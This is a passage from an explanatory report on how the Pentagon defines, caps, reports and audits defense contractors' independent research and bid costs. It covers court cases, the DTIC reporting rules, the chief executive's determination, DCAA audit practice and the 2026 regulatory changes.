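Bryson, writing for the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, upheld the result for different reasons. He found both the text and the history inconclusive, so he turned to the definition of bid and proposal costs, which excludes work "required in the performance of a contract" in the same words. The Cost Accounting Standards Board had published an interpretation of how CAS 402, which requires companies to treat like costs alike, applies to bid costs.

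*9904.402–61 Interpretation*, reproduced by FindLaw, allows a company to charge some proposals directly to a contract and others to overhead. The circumstances differ because a proposal that an existing contract specifically requires relates only to that contract, while other proposals relate to all of the company's work. Bryson concluded that "required" means "specifically required" for bids, and he saw no reason to give the same words a different meaning for research.

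This is a reasonable way to settle an ambiguous phrase, but the interpretation gives it only limited support. It explains when a company may treat proposals differently, but doesn't define the phrase. It also lets a company treat every proposal as overhead, including required ones, if it does so consistently and the costs are fairly distributed. Bids also seldom raise the difficult question, because a company can usually perform a contract without writing a proposal the contract never asked for, whereas it often can't deliver a rocket motor without designing it.

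Bryson's practical argument is stronger. Suppose an upgrade costs $10 million and the company expects to sell the motor to five customers. If the first contract has to bear every cost necessary to perform it, that contract carries the full $10 million and the other four carry none. The company must then charge the first customer far more than the others or lose money on that sale. Ellis's cutoff at signing would reduce this problem only if the company finished most of the upgrade before it had a customer.

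The government warned that contractors would "game the system" by moving the costs of commercial contracts into overhead. Bryson replied that the Pentagon supports independent research because it benefits several contracts, including commercial ones. That explains why some sharing is proper, but it doesn't remove the incentive to shift costs in the segment A example. The safeguards in ATK's case were that the company had a settled practice that officials had reviewed, that it disclosed the charge, and that Mitsubishi had bargained over the upgrade and declined to buy it.

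### Why the two tests can still give different answers

Crowell & Moring's *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* (2005), written after ATK's victory at trial, attributed the difference between the cases to their facts. That explanation is right for the tankers, since design work that a contract calls for fails both Bryson's test and Ellis's. It is less clearly right for the rocket motor. Under Ellis's test, ATK could have counted the cost of work it did before it had a binding contract with Mitsubishi as IR&D, but probably not the cost of any work necessary to perform the contract after that.

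A contractor choosing between the two readings would prefer Bryson's, which comes from an appeals court, over Ellis's, which comes from a trial court. But the DCAA guidance chapter *Independent Research & Development and Bid & Proposal Costs*, which cites a 2014 memorandum and so postdates Bryson's ruling, tells auditors to exclude from the research pool both work that a contract specifically requires and work that the contract doesn't mention but that is necessary to perform it. The second exclusion is Ellis's test. An auditor who follows it could object to ATK's upgrade even though the Federal Circuit allowed it, and a contracting officer would then have to decide which reading to apply.

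Bryson's test is easier to check, since an auditor can look for the work in the contract. But it gives the parties to a commercial contract some control over what the government pays, because they write the contract the auditor reads. Ellis's test removes much of that control, but it requires an engineering judgment about what each contract really needed. Contractors complained about that kind of judgment in 1977.

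### The General Dynamics prosecution

Proving that a company misclassified work on purpose is harder still. In 1985 the government indicted General Dynamics and four present and former executives over the DIVAD, an anti-aircraft gun meant to accompany Army tanks. One of the executives, James Beggs, who by then headed NASA, resigned.

The Army had given General Dynamics and Ford Aerospace competing contracts to develop prototypes. General Dynamics' contract was worth about $39 million, but the company spent more. Prosecutors said it hid $7.5 million of the overrun by charging it to independent research and bid preparation, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *General Dynamics under Pentagon's gun again*. They said this reduced the company's losses by $3.2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Director of NASA, 3 Others Indicted*. That is about 43 cents for each dollar moved,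 compared with 65 cents in the segment A example.

The case depended on what General Dynamics had promised. Prosecutors said the contract had a firm fixed price, so the company had to finish the prototypes and pay for any overrun itself. General Dynamics said it had promised only its best efforts within the $39 million. If so, the contract didn't require work beyond that amount, and the company may have been entitled to charge that work to independent research.

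The company asked for the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which specializes in such disputes, to interpret the contract before any criminal trial, and a district judge paused the case. An appeals court lifted the pause in April 1987 in a two-to-one vote, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

The Justice Department dropped the charges that June. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Prosecution in Sgt. York Gun Fraud Case* reported that prosecutors had found that Pentagon negotiators deliberately put the best-efforts wording into the contract. The negotiators had removed it at one point, then restored it when bidders objected. Some Pentagon analysts had warned that a company could deliver a "bucket of bolts" and still comply with such a contract. Prosecutors conceded that the company's interpretation, which they had earlier called "a smoke screen," was correct.

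The prosecution ended because of memoranda about the contract negotiations and an interview with the former Army official who had negotiated the contract. The company's cost records did not contain this evidence. They could show that engineers had charged their time to research, but not whether the company still owed the Army that work. General Dynamics later blamed DCAA, whose audit had started the case, and alleged that the auditors had failed to read the contract competently, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The company was an aggrieved party, but prosecutors had made the same mistake about the contract and took a year and a half to correct it.

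## Which projects qualify for payment and what must be reported to the Pentagon

A project can meet the definition of independent research and still be of no use to the armed forces. A shipyard that designs a cruise ship before any customer has signed a contract is doing independent research, and CAS 420 would allocate part of the cost to its defense contracts. Since the 1970s, the government has used further tests to decide whether the Pentagon should pay for such work. These tests have become easier to pass, and the decision has moved from government officials to the contractor's chief executive.

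### From negotiated ceilings to "potential interest"

In the 1970s the Pentagon relied on the ceilings in advance agreements and on the requirement that projects have a potential relationship to a military function. A ceiling reduced what a company recovered without anyone having to reject a project. If segment A, with a $28 million research pool, had accepted a ceiling of $24 million, its defense contracts would have covered seven-eighths of that, or $21 million, instead of $24.5 million.

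A 1991 statute broadened the test, requiring only that a project be of "potential interest" to the Pentagon. For major contractors, the administrative contracting officer decided whether a project met this test. The Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from the website where DTIC now collects project reports, lists the seven purposes in the statute that guided these officers. A project could qualify by improving future weapons, lowering the cost of buying and running military systems, or developing technologies that the law identified as critical. It could also qualify by strengthening the defense industrial base, making American industry more competitive, promoting technologies with both military and civilian uses, or helping the environment.

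Most industrial research probably serves at least one of these purposes. Even the cruise ship might have qualified, since designing it would help keep a naval shipyard's engineers employed. An officer could use the test to question a project, but a company with competent legal advice could usually cite a purpose on the list that the project served.

### The duty to report projects

The officers also needed to know what the projects were. The Pentagon had reduced its technical exchanges with industry in the 1990s, partly to protect the independence of contractors' research. That reduction broke the link between the funding and its technological purpose, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Independent Research and Development Technical Descriptions* (2012). In 2010, companies also told Pentagon staff that they wanted to know the department's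 investment priorities so that they could plan their own research, according to the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *About the DoD Innovation Marketplace*.

DTIC already had a database for project data, and by 2004 it had online instructions for companies on how to submit it. DTIC would put the data on a secure website unless a company objected. In March 2011 the Pentagon proposed making these reports a condition of payment for any contractor with more than $50,000 a year of independent research. Companies thought the $50,000 threshold was far too low, and some thought it applied to individual projects. The final rule took effect on January 30, 2012. It applied only to major contractors, whose threshold is $11 million, and encouraged smaller ones to report voluntarily.

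Four parties commented on the proposal. One argued that the 1991 statute didn't require companies to report anything. The Department of Defense replied that the statute required it to regulate these payments and allowed it to set up regular ways for contractors to send information about their progress. Both were right about the statute, which allowed the Department to require reports but didn't oblige it to.

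The commenters' best argument was that the penalty was out of proportion. When a contractor fails to submit a required report, the government normally treats it as a breach of contract and considers how much it matters. Under the new rule, the contractor would lose reimbursement for the project. A company that forgot to file a short summary of the $4 million chip project could lose the Pentagon's $2.8 million share. The Department answered that contracting officers needed the reports to decide whether projects were of potential interest. That answer does not explain why the loss should be so large when an officer could ask for a missing report.

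The Defense Innovation Marketplace warned companies that the cost of an unreported project is "expressly unallowable." If a company bills the government for it anyway, the government can charge penalties in addition to disallowing the cost.

Another commenter complained that the rule didn't define "project" and that many companies tracked research only by charge number or cost center. The Department replied that CAS 420 already required companies to account for research by project, so a company that didn't was violating the standard if the amounts were material. The reporting duty therefore relies on the standard's requirement to account for research by project.

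Commenters also doubted that contracting officers and auditors had the technical knowledge to judge a project from its description. One wanted the Pentagon to require help from a technical specialist. The Pentagon declined, saying it expected officers to consult specialists when needed.

Compliance began slowly. A February 2014 memorandum gave companies until the end of their 2014 fiscal year to report projects from 2012 and 2013.

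### The duty to meet an official before starting

When a company reports its research to the Pentagon after the end of the year, it has already paid for the work. In February 2016 the Pentagon proposed that major contractors also discuss each new project with a suitable official before spending anything on it. The final rule, published that November, made this "technical interchange" another condition of payment. The company had to enter the official's name and the meeting date in the DTIC database.

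Three of the nine parties that commented on the rule expressed support. The critics thought companies would shift money toward projects that an identifiable official already liked, making early-stage research harder to pursue. They also pointed out that the officials at these meetings might not share the Pentagon's long-term priorities. Several said the rule would revive the technical reviews of contractors' research that the Pentagon had once held and Congress had rejected.

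The Department insisted that an interchange was an informal conversation and that nobody had to approve a project. That was accurate, since the text required only that the meeting take place. But it doesn't fully answer the first objection, because a company would have reason to drop a project if its most likely customer showed no interest, even if the customer couldn't forbid it.

The critics also asked what would happen if no official would meet with a company. The company could not recover any cost incurred before the meeting, so an official could hold up a project by not returning calls. The Department named a central research office that contractors could contact if they had trouble arranging a meeting, but it set no deadline for officials to respond. It also refused to exempt small projects, because that would require companies to estimate the cost of research before they began it.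 It did drop a proposal to require a summary of results in companies' annual updates.

The meeting requirement lasted less than two years. The Pentagon waived it in 2017 and removed it from the regulations on August 24, 2018 (Department of Defense, 2018). The notice on the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Government Portal* calls it "an unneeded requirement," although in 2016 the Department had called the meetings "key" to keeping companies and their customers aware of each other's work.

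### The chief executive's determination

Congress moved in the opposite direction with section 824 of the annual defense authorization act, which became law in December 2016, a month after the Pentagon published the interchange rule. The section bars regulations that infringe on a contractor's freedom to choose which technologies to pursue, as long as its chief executive determines that the spending "will advance the needs" of the Pentagon for future technology and advanced capability. The Pentagon proposed an implementing rule in September 2021 and made it final on January 31, 2023.

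Under the 2023 rule, contracting officers no longer decide whether a project is of potential interest. The rule also deleted the list of seven purposes. Some contractors regretted losing the list because they had found it useful. The Department of Defense replied that the deletion followed from the change in the law.

The proposed rule would have required contractors to submit a statement that the chief executive had made the determination. One commenter argued that the statute didn't require chief executives to make determinations. Others thought the paperwork would overburden small businesses and companies new to defense work, or worried that a company might be denied reimbursement because of the form of its statement. The Department agreed that the statute didn't require a submission, removed the requirement, and said that payment would not depend on submitting a statement.

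It made few other concessions on the determination itself:

- Several commenters called the test ambiguous, subjective or impractical. The Department kept it because the statute linked the determination to the needs that the Pentagon communicates to industry.
- One wanted to replace "will advance" with "are reasonably expected to," since nobody can know how research will turn out. The Department kept "will" because the statute uses it.
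- Several wanted the chief executive to be able to delegate the decision. The Department answered that the statute requires the chief executive to make it, whatever that person's formal title.

The commenter who objected to "will" had a good point, because much research fails and a chief executive who took the word literally could include very little basic research in the total. The Defense Innovation Marketplace has told companies that the Pentagon does not expect every project to succeed. A determination therefore probably has to be about a project's purpose, although the regulation doesn't include that interpretation.

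This control is unusual because the amount the Pentagon may pay depends partly on a number that the company's chief executive decides and the company doesn't have to file. The regulation doesn't specify when the chief executive must decide, how detailed the determination must be or what records the company must keep. A contracting officer can no longer refuse to pay for a project by finding that it lacks potential interest. The officer can still ask whether its cost is reasonable, and the Department said in 2023 that the government would keep checking this through routine audits.

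The chief executive's determination is weak evidence that the research is useful to the Pentagon, because the chief executive has the most to gain when more research qualifies. Still, there is a case for leaving the decision to the company. Contractors are meant to choose their own independent research, and an official who knows only the Pentagon's current programs may be a poor judge of a technology that would replace them. Companies made much the same argument against the 2016 meetings.

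### What the present rule requires

The current conditions are in the Department of Defense's *Part 231*, at section 231.205-18. Whether a company has to report its projects depends on the previous year's costs. A company is a major contractor if its covered segments allocated more than $11 million of independent research and bid costs to covered contracts. A covered segment is a product division that allocated more than $1.1 million of these costs. Covered contracts are Pentagon contracts and subcontracts above the simplified acquisition threshold, the limit for the government's simpler buying procedures, but they exclude fixed-price contracts without cost incentives. (A cost incentive adjusts what the contractor earns according to the actual cost.)

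Suppose segment A is a whole company with the same $28 million pool and $800 million base. It allocated $17.5 million of research costs to cost-type defense contracts, so it will be a major contractor next year if those contracts are large enough to be covered. The $7 million it allocated to ordinary fixed-price defense contracts doesn't count toward the threshold.

If $200 million of the company's defense work were cost-type and $500 million fixed-price, only $7 million of research would count. The company would then not have to report unless it also allocated more than $4 million of bid costs to covered contracts. The defense contracts would bear the same $24.5 million of research costs in both cases. One commenter on the 2023 rule wanted to leave bid costs out of the calculation, but the Department considered this outside the rule's scope.

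A major contractor must report every project whose cost it wants to recover. It must update its reports at least annually, within three months of the end of its fiscal year, and again when a project is complete. There is no minimum project size. The Defense Innovation Marketplace told companies to report even projects they canceled after spending very little, though a description of two or three sentences is enough for those.

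Companies below the threshold may also report, which the Marketplace presents as a way to show their work to more potential customers. The Marketplace has said that more than half of the projects in the database came from companies that didn't have to report. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 rule, in which the Department of Defense said that 31 contractors had historically made 99 percent of the submissions, though the two statements may cover different periods.

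All contractors must report independent research costs and bid costs separately from other indirect costs. The Pentagon proposed a new contract clause to collect these figures for DCAA's annual report to Congress. It dropped the clause as unnecessary after companies said their annual cost submissions already contained the information.

### How the cap works

Reporting a project doesn't guarantee payment of its full allocated cost. The research costs that Pentagon contracts may pay cannot exceed the lesser of two amounts:

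1. The contracts' allocable share of the company's total research costs.
2. The total research cost that the chief executive has determined will advance the Pentagon's needs, as the Pentagon has described them to industry.

Segment A's defense contracts have an allocable share of $24.5 million. If the chief executive determines that $26 million of the $28 million will advance the Pentagon's needs, the allowable amount is still $24.5 million, because that is the smaller figure. If the chief executive determines that only $20 million will, the allowable amount falls to $20 million.

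The company may lose less than $4.5 million in cash, because it has already agreed on the prices of its fixed-price contracts. The cap applies to the total for all defense contracts, with no formula for dividing it among them. If the company reduced the charge to each type of contract in the same proportion, it would lose about $3.2 million, because the government would reimburse about $14.3 million under its cost-type contracts instead of $17.5 million. The company would also have less research cost to justify the prices of its next fixed-price contracts.

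The first amount covers only the research allocated to defense contracts, while the second covers all of the company's research. The cap therefore limits recovery only if the useful fraction of the company's research is smaller than the defense fraction of its base. Segment A's defense fraction is seven-eighths, so it can spend $3.5 million on projects with no value to the Pentagon and still recover its full allocable share.

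A company with more commercial work can spend a larger share of its research pool on projects that aren't useful to the Pentagon. If only half of an $800 million base is defense work, the defense share of a $28 million pool is $14 million, and the company needs only $14 million of research that is useful to the Pentagon. The other half of the pool could go to consumer products, and the defense contracts would still bear half the cost of every project, including those.

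A stricter rule could remove irrelevant projects from the pool before allocating the rest. With $20 million of useful research and $8 million of other research, segment A's defense contracts would be charged seven-eighths of $20 million, or $17.5 million, rather than the $20 million that the cap permits. The cap in effect treats commercial contracts as paying for the irrelevant projects first. This is generous to contractors, but it ensures that the Pentagon never pays more in total than the cost of the research the chief executive considers useful to it.

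The cap's scope is less clear. Commenters on the 2023 rule asked the Pentagon to limit any requirement for a chief executive's determination to major contractors. The Pentagon clarified in response that the reporting conditions apply only to major contractors. The paragraph that contains the cap has no such limit, although the rule exempts product divisions below $1.1 million. As worded, the rule could exempt a medium-sized contractor from reporting its projects but still require a determination from its chief executive.

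### What a report contains and who may read it

In 2012 the Department said that it needed only a concise overview of a project, one and a half to two pages long. The online form includes:

- The project's title and number.
- A description of the work and keywords for searching.
- The company's approximate spending on the project in the current fiscal year.
- The technology readiness level, a rating of how close the technology is to working use.
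- The project's status, which is new, continuing or complete.

If a company plans to spend $2 million on a project this year and $1 million next year, it reports $2 million now and $1 million in the next update. It uses the same title or tracking number each time so readers can follow the project. If nothing has changed, it resubmits the old entry with a note saying so. The final report should give the last readiness level and any advances of interest. The spending figure is only a guide to the project's size, and officials don't reconcile it with the company's bills.

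The form is for unclassified information only. The January 2012 instructions from the Defense Innovation Marketplace (2012) called for unclassified data even when the project as a whole was classified. The Marketplace's later answers to companies exempt classified projects from reporting and leave each company to support those costs through its existing procedure with its contracting officer.

In 2012, companies worried mainly that their trade secrets would leak from the database. They asked for encryption, a promise that only Pentagon personnel would see the reports, and a rule requiring the Pentagon to get written permission before sharing them with its support contractors, which may compete with the companies that file. The Department of Defense replied that DTIC had adequate controls and that existing law on proprietary information would continue to apply. It also said that the reports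 were exempt from public disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

Another commenter feared that early disclosure would force companies to seek patents on technologies that might never work. The Department replied that companies control how specific their reports are. That control is probably their strongest protection, but it also limits what the Pentagon can learn, because a company can meet the reporting condition with a description that reveals very little.

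Access to the reports is now more restricted than the companies had asked for. Only the Pentagon's civilian employees and service members may apply, and the Defense Innovation Marketplace requires them to explain why they need the information and how they will use it. They may not share it, even with contractors working in their own offices. An employee who reveals it can face a fine, imprisonment and dismissal under the Trade Secrets Act. Every screen and printout is marked proprietary. Companies can't see each other's reports. They also can't look up their own after filing, and must contact an administrator to correct one.

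According to the Marketplace, the database contains more than 71,130 projects. Shareholders, journalists and rival companies cannot compare any of them with the contractor's other statements about its research.

### The 2026 deadline and the rewritten regulations

Contractors could not file on time in 2026. Nalley (2026) reports that the filing site was offline from November 2025 until about April 20, 2026, because of cyber vulnerabilities, in *Deadline for Submitting IR&D Project Reporting in DTIC is Rapidly Approaching*, an article for the consultancy Redstone GCI. She writes that the Pentagon's contracting policy office issued a memorandum on April 9 giving contractors until May 31 to file everything. For a company whose fiscal year ends in December, this was two months later than the usual March 31 deadline, but only about six weeks after the site reopened. Nalley's clients also told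 her that they could no longer upload all their projects together and had to enter each one separately.

Nalley also writes that major contractors must submit an "executive-level certification" with their reports. The regulation doesn't require this, and the Pentagon deliberately removed the nearest equivalent, a statement about the chief executive's determination, from the 2023 rule. She may mean the determination, which the chief executive must make but the company doesn't have to file. DTIC's own filing page, the Defense Innovation Marketplace's *Industry Portal*, mentions neither a certification nor the May deadline. According to the page, the site was still accepting submissions only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays while security staff scanned it.

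The Pentagon was rewriting its purchasing regulations during the same months, as part of a government-wide effort to shorten such rules. Since February 1, 2026, contracting officers have used the text in the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 31* instead of the published version of section 231.205-18. The new text keeps the $11 million and $1.1 million thresholds, the duty to report projects, the three-month deadline and the cap. It moves the encouragement for smaller contractors to report voluntarily from the regulation to the accompanying guidance.

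The new definition of a covered segment seems to contain a drafting mistake. The old definition excluded divisions that allocated less than $1.1 million. The new one lists them as a type of covered segment and then exempts them from the limits on payment. This shouldn't affect which companies are major contractors, because the rule still leaves small divisions out of the $11 million calculation.

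The new wording is interim, and the Pentagon plans to follow it with formal rulemaking in which companies can comment, according to *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley. The cap also depends on the rules in Part 242 of the regulations for how the Pentagon communicates its needs to industry. The Department of Defense's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* dates the rewrite of that part to March 6, 2026.

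## How government auditors check the costs and what they disallow

Government officials look at a year's independent research costs twice, first as a forecast and later as actual spending. Engineers at the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) can judge the research itself, and accountants at the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) trace the costs through the company's books. Neither agency examines every project. DCAA can only recommend that the government refuse a cost.

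### The forecast and DCMA's technical review

Suppose segment A is still a whole company with an $800 million base, including $500 million of cost-type defense contracts. It expects to spend $25.6 million on research next year, so it proposes a rate of 3.2 percent. The contracting officer can ask a DCMA technical specialist to review the projects, and DCAA can audit the proposed rate.

According to GAO's 2020 description, the specialists check that each project fits one of the four areas of independent research and that its forecast cost is reasonable. They also look for tasks that another contract already requires. At the time, they also judged whether a project was of potential interest to the Pentagon, but the 2023 rule removed that test. In a fuller assessment, they interview the people who lead the research, review the company's procedures for managing it and evaluate the project descriptions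 in the DTIC database.

An accountant can confirm that a company has budgeted for 20 engineers at the correct wages, but it probably takes an engineer to notice that the work needs only five.

If a company has many projects, the specialists can review a sample. DCMA sets the sample's size based on the projects' cost and risk, and its officials told GAO that the samples usually cover most of the money. Small projects are therefore the most likely to go without technical review.

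Suppose the specialist finds that a $1.6 million project repeats work under an existing contract. The contracting officer removes its cost from the forecast, and the two sides agree on a rate of 3 percent. If they couldn't agree, the officer alone could set a recommended rate for government negotiators to use. The company prices its new contracts at 3 percent. It can still carry out the disputed project and claim the cost at the end of the year, when the officials would have to consider it again.

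During the year, DCMA's cost monitors compare actual spending with the forecast, and the officer may adjust the rates if the two differ significantly. Segment A spends $28 million, or 3.5 percent of its base. If it billed its cost-type contracts at 3 percent, it has received $15 million and will claim another $2.5 million.

### The annual submission and the decision to audit

A company whose fiscal year ends in December must submit its actual costs by June 30. Calabrese (2026), in *Reorganized and Refocused*, his account of a webinar with a DCAA representative, notes that only contracting officials can extend the deadline. DCAA first uses a checklist to see whether the submission is complete, and may send it back several times. The consultancy CohnReznick reports that DCAA has now automated these checks.

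DCAA doesn't audit every complete submission. It rates each one as low, medium or high risk, then uses the rating and the amount of money involved to decide which ones to audit. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025) gives some of the selection rates:

- DCAA audits high-risk submissions every year if they cover more than $1 billion of costs on contracts whose final price depends on actual costs.
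- It audits between 0.5 and 10 percent of low-risk submissions covering up to $99 million.
- If it doesn't select a low-risk submission, it sends the contracting officer a memorandum saying so.

Until January 2020, the threshold for annual audits of high-risk submissions was $250 million. Segment A has about $500 million of cost-type work, so under that threshold DCAA would probably have audited it every year if it was rated high-risk. Under the current threshold, DCAA may skip it in some years.

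An audit may also leave out research costs. Auditors first assess risk to choose which kinds of cost to test, looking at the size of each cost and how it has changed since the previous year. A DCAA official told GAO that research would probably get more attention if it made up a large part of general and administrative costs and had increased substantially.

This comparison helps auditors notice a sudden change more than a long-standing practice. If segment A moved $5 million of contract design work into its research pool for the first time, the pool would jump from $28 million to $33 million, and an auditor might ask why. If the segment had done this every year for a decade, the comparison would show no such jump.

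### DCAA's three questions

When auditors choose research costs to test, they first look for the projects in the DTIC database. A major contractor's cost is unallowable if the project's entry is missing or outdated. *Independent Research & Development and Bid & Proposal Costs*, the DCAA guidance chapter, also tells auditors to compare each project's description in the database with the one in the company's records.

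A matching entry shows that the company reported the project, but not that its engineers did the work. Auditors then ask three questions about the costs.

Auditors document how the company distinguishes independent research from work it charges directly to contracts, and check whether that practice follows the definition. For segment A's $5 million of design work, useful evidence would include the internal authorization that opened the project, the engineers' time records and the statements of work in the company's contracts for similar products. If a contract calls for a radar design and the project produced the same design on the same schedule, the company probably should have charged the cost to that contract. Auditors also apply Ellis's broad reading of what a contract requires.

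Time records show which project an engineer charged, but she may have worked on something else. Auditors can interview employees about what they are working on, and DCAA's *Audit Planning* (2021) tells auditors not to give the contractor the specific dates of these interviews in advance. The interviews have to take place while the work is under way, because by the time a company submits its costs, the engineer may have been on another project for a year.

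**Is the cost allowable?** A real research project can still include costs that the government shouldn't pay. Auditors check whether the amounts are reasonable and whether the company has carried over costs from an earlier year, which are usually unallowable unless a contract specifically allows them. If a company and a federal laboratory run a $3 million joint project under a cooperative agreement and the government pays $1 million, the company can put only its own $2 million in the research pool.

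To check the cap, an auditor has to ask for the chief executive's determination, because the company doesn't file it.

**Did the company allocate the cost under CAS 420?** Auditors compare the company's accounting practices with its submission and with the standard. Much of this is arithmetic that an accountant can check without understanding the research. In the earlier example of a special allocation, segment A charged $500,000 of research to a commercial contract. If it took that contract out of the base but left the $500,000 in the pool, it would charge the $500,000 twice.

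Checking other parts of the allocation requires engineering knowledge. If a home office says a project benefits two segments, an auditor needs someone who understands the technology to judge whether it also benefits a third. DCMA's specialists told GAO that they help DCAA verify that companies have allocated project costs appropriately.

### From a questioned cost to a settlement

If the auditors conclude that the $5 million of design work belonged to a fixed-price contract, they question the cost and present the finding to the company. The company can agree, agree in part or disagree, and can offer more evidence. The final report includes the company's response and DCAA's reply. If the problem is a violation of a Cost Accounting Standard, the company can submit a plan to correct it.

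The contracting officer then negotiates the final rates. The company can still give the officer new documents, such as records showing that most of the work took place before it signed the contract. Negotiation memoranda might also change the officer's view of what the contract required, as they changed prosecutors' view in the General Dynamics case. An officer who thinks the government faces unnecessary risk in the meantime can suspend payment of the disputed costs.

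If the officer accepts the whole finding, the $5 million is moved back to the contract and the government pays about $3.25 million less for research on cost-type contracts. The government saves less than the questioned cost because other customers would have paid part of it.

An audit of actual costs has less effect on fixed-price contracts because the parties have already agreed on the price. For some of those contracts, DCAA can instead audit whether the company got a higher price by withholding accurate cost data during the negotiations. For example, a company might have canceled a large research project before the negotiations but still used the old forecast rate. Congress has raised the threshold for requiring certified cost data from $2 million to $10 million for defense contracts signed after June 30, 2026, according to Calabrese, so fewer contracts will be open to this check.

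### What the government removed from forecasts

Public figures on questioned research costs are scarce. The most useful are in GAO's 2020 study, which includes a DCMA analysis of forward pricing rate agreements and recommended rates finalized between October 2014 and February 2020. The Pentagon questioned about $630 million of $14.4 billion in projected independent research costs, from 10 of 32 agreements and recommendations. It eventually removed $202 million, about 1.4 percent of what the contractors had proposed.

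The Pentagon removed about a third of the amount it had questioned. DCMA officials said additional documents from contractors often resolve their initial concerns. Some of the questioned costs were probably proper from the start but poorly documented, though the government may also have conceded some good objections in negotiation. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

The 1.4 percent is based on forecasts, so it can include honest overestimates of next year's costs and isn't the rate at which contractors misreport their research. It also leaves out errors in projects that nobody reviewed. The rates covered business segments of nine contractors, which the study doesn't present as a sample of the industry. The study also doesn't make clear whether the $14.4 billion came from the 10 agreements and recommendations or from all 32.

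The figure also excludes the effect of any violations of the Cost Accounting Standards and any costs questioned in audits of actual costs. If segment A had forecast its research correctly and then charged $5 million of contract work to the pool during the year, the overcharge would not have appeared in the forecast.

### Penalties and false claims

A company that loses an ordinary dispute over a questioned cost isn't reimbursed for it but pays no penalty. If losing the reimbursement were the only consequence, companies would have little reason not to claim doubtful costs. But the government can charge a penalty when a cost is expressly unallowable, meaning that a law, regulation or contract specifically rules it out.

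For example, suppose segment A includes $400,000 of lobbying in the cost of a research project, and the normal allocation would charge $250,000 of it to cost-type defense contracts. The government can refuse the $250,000 and charge a penalty of the same amount, plus interest on anything it has already paid. The penalty doubles if the government had previously told the company that the cost was unallowable. The company can avoid the penalty by withdrawing the cost before the audit begins.

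DCAA has changed its position on whether this penalty applies to projects missing from the DTIC database. The version of *Independent Research & Development and Bid & Proposal Costs* in use in 2016 said it did, because the reporting rule was explicit enough to leave "no uncertainty". That matches the Defense Innovation Marketplace's warning to companies. DCAA reversed its position in the 2023 version of the chapter, so a company that forgets to report a project probably loses only the reimbursement.

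The older chapter's reasoning would also make a penalty hard to justify in many disputes over whether a contract required the work. Two federal courts have read the exclusion for contract-required work differently, so a company can often argue that the rule didn't clearly forbid the charge.

The False Claims Act applies to more serious cases. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Segment A's $3.25 million overcharge could cost it $9.75 million before those penalties. Employees can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. An engineer may know that she charged contract work to a research project, even if the accounts look normal.

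The government also has to prove what the company knew, the question that Ellis left open in the tanker case.

### The backlog

At the end of fiscal year 2011, DCAA had a backlog of more than 20,000 audits of actual costs. The backlog covered hundreds of billions of dollars in unsettled costs, and some of the submissions dated from 1996. Delays like these make research costs especially hard to check, because the engineers may have left and nobody may remember why the company opened a project.

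DCAA tried to reduce the backlog by auditing fewer low-risk submissions and combining several years in one audit. It missed its target of clearing the backlog by fiscal year 2016. Congress barred it from auditing actual costs for civilian agencies until it caught up, and later required it to finish most audits within 12 months of receiving an adequate submission.

The backlog was largely gone by the end of fiscal year 2018. DCAA officials told GAO that this was mostly because risk-based sampling reduced the number of submissions they had to audit. That may have been a sensible use of limited staff, but the smaller backlog is not evidence that auditors checked more of the costs.

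The number of DCAA auditors has since fallen from 4,148 in fiscal year 2018 to 3,504 in 2023. Actual-cost audits by the agency's own staff fell from 611 in 2020 to 466 in 2023. It used some of the time it saved to examine contractors' accounting systems, their compliance with the Cost Accounting Standards and the data behind their prices. It completed 650 of those audits in 2022, up from fewer than 300 a year in 2018 and 2019. These audits could help with research costs, because a fault in a company's accounting system can affect every project for years.

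### Private accounting firms

Congress also told the Pentagon to use private accounting firms to help clear the backlog. The Pentagon awarded the first orders in March 2019, after most of the backlog had disappeared. From fiscal years 2020 through 2023, the firms completed 485 of DCAA's 2,408 audits of actual costs, or 20 percent.

The firms must be free of conflicts of interest, sign nondisclosure agreements where appropriate and follow government auditing standards. They may not use a contractor's data to compete for other contracts, and their working papers become the Pentagon's property. Some contractors were still reluctant to give the firms data, according to officials and the firms' representatives.

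| Average, fiscal years 2020–2023 | DCAA staff | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Audits per year | 481 | 121 |
| Estimated cost per audit | $384,731 | $45,257 |
| Estimated savings per dollar spent | $2.38 | $0.35 |

These averages cover all kinds of contract costs, and GAO warned against comparing the two groups directly. DCAA gives the firms simpler, less risky audits, while its own staff audit the major defense contractors. The firms would therefore cost less and find less even if their auditors were as good as DCAA's.

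The quality of the firms' work is also in dispute. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors* (2025) examined 16 of their audits. According to GAO, 11 didn't fully meet government auditing standards, with problems including weak evidence, inadequate samples and poor documentation. The Inspector General asked DCAA to determine whether to withdraw or revise eight of the reports. DCAA refused. It acknowledged that some documentation could have been better but considered the evidence sufficient, and said closer supervision would be excessive for low-risk audits.

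DCAA's own quality ratings were much higher. GAO looked at 57 of the firms' audits, including six that the Inspector General had also reviewed. DCAA found that 23 met every requirement on its checklists, and it rated the rest at 96 percent or higher. But the checklists, which had at least 91 items, included arithmetic, grammar and whether a report contained all its expected parts, so an audit could score well even if it rested on too little evidence. The Inspector General's findings therefore make it harder to tell how much of the firms' low return came from easy assignments and how much from errors the firms missed.

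DCAA had planned to give the firms 200 audits a year from 2021, but they never completed more than 136 in a year. GAO recommended that DCAA formally assess how much to use the firms in future, and the Pentagon promised Congress a plan by April 30, 2026.

### Changes to the audits in 2026

DCAA reorganized in October 2025. It used to have separate offices for particular large contractors, such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. It now groups its auditors by whether they cover Army, Navy or Air Force contracts. Calabrese reports that audits of large contractors' actual costs now take six to eight months, down from about a year. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 delayed some of them, but DCAA said it had largely caught up.

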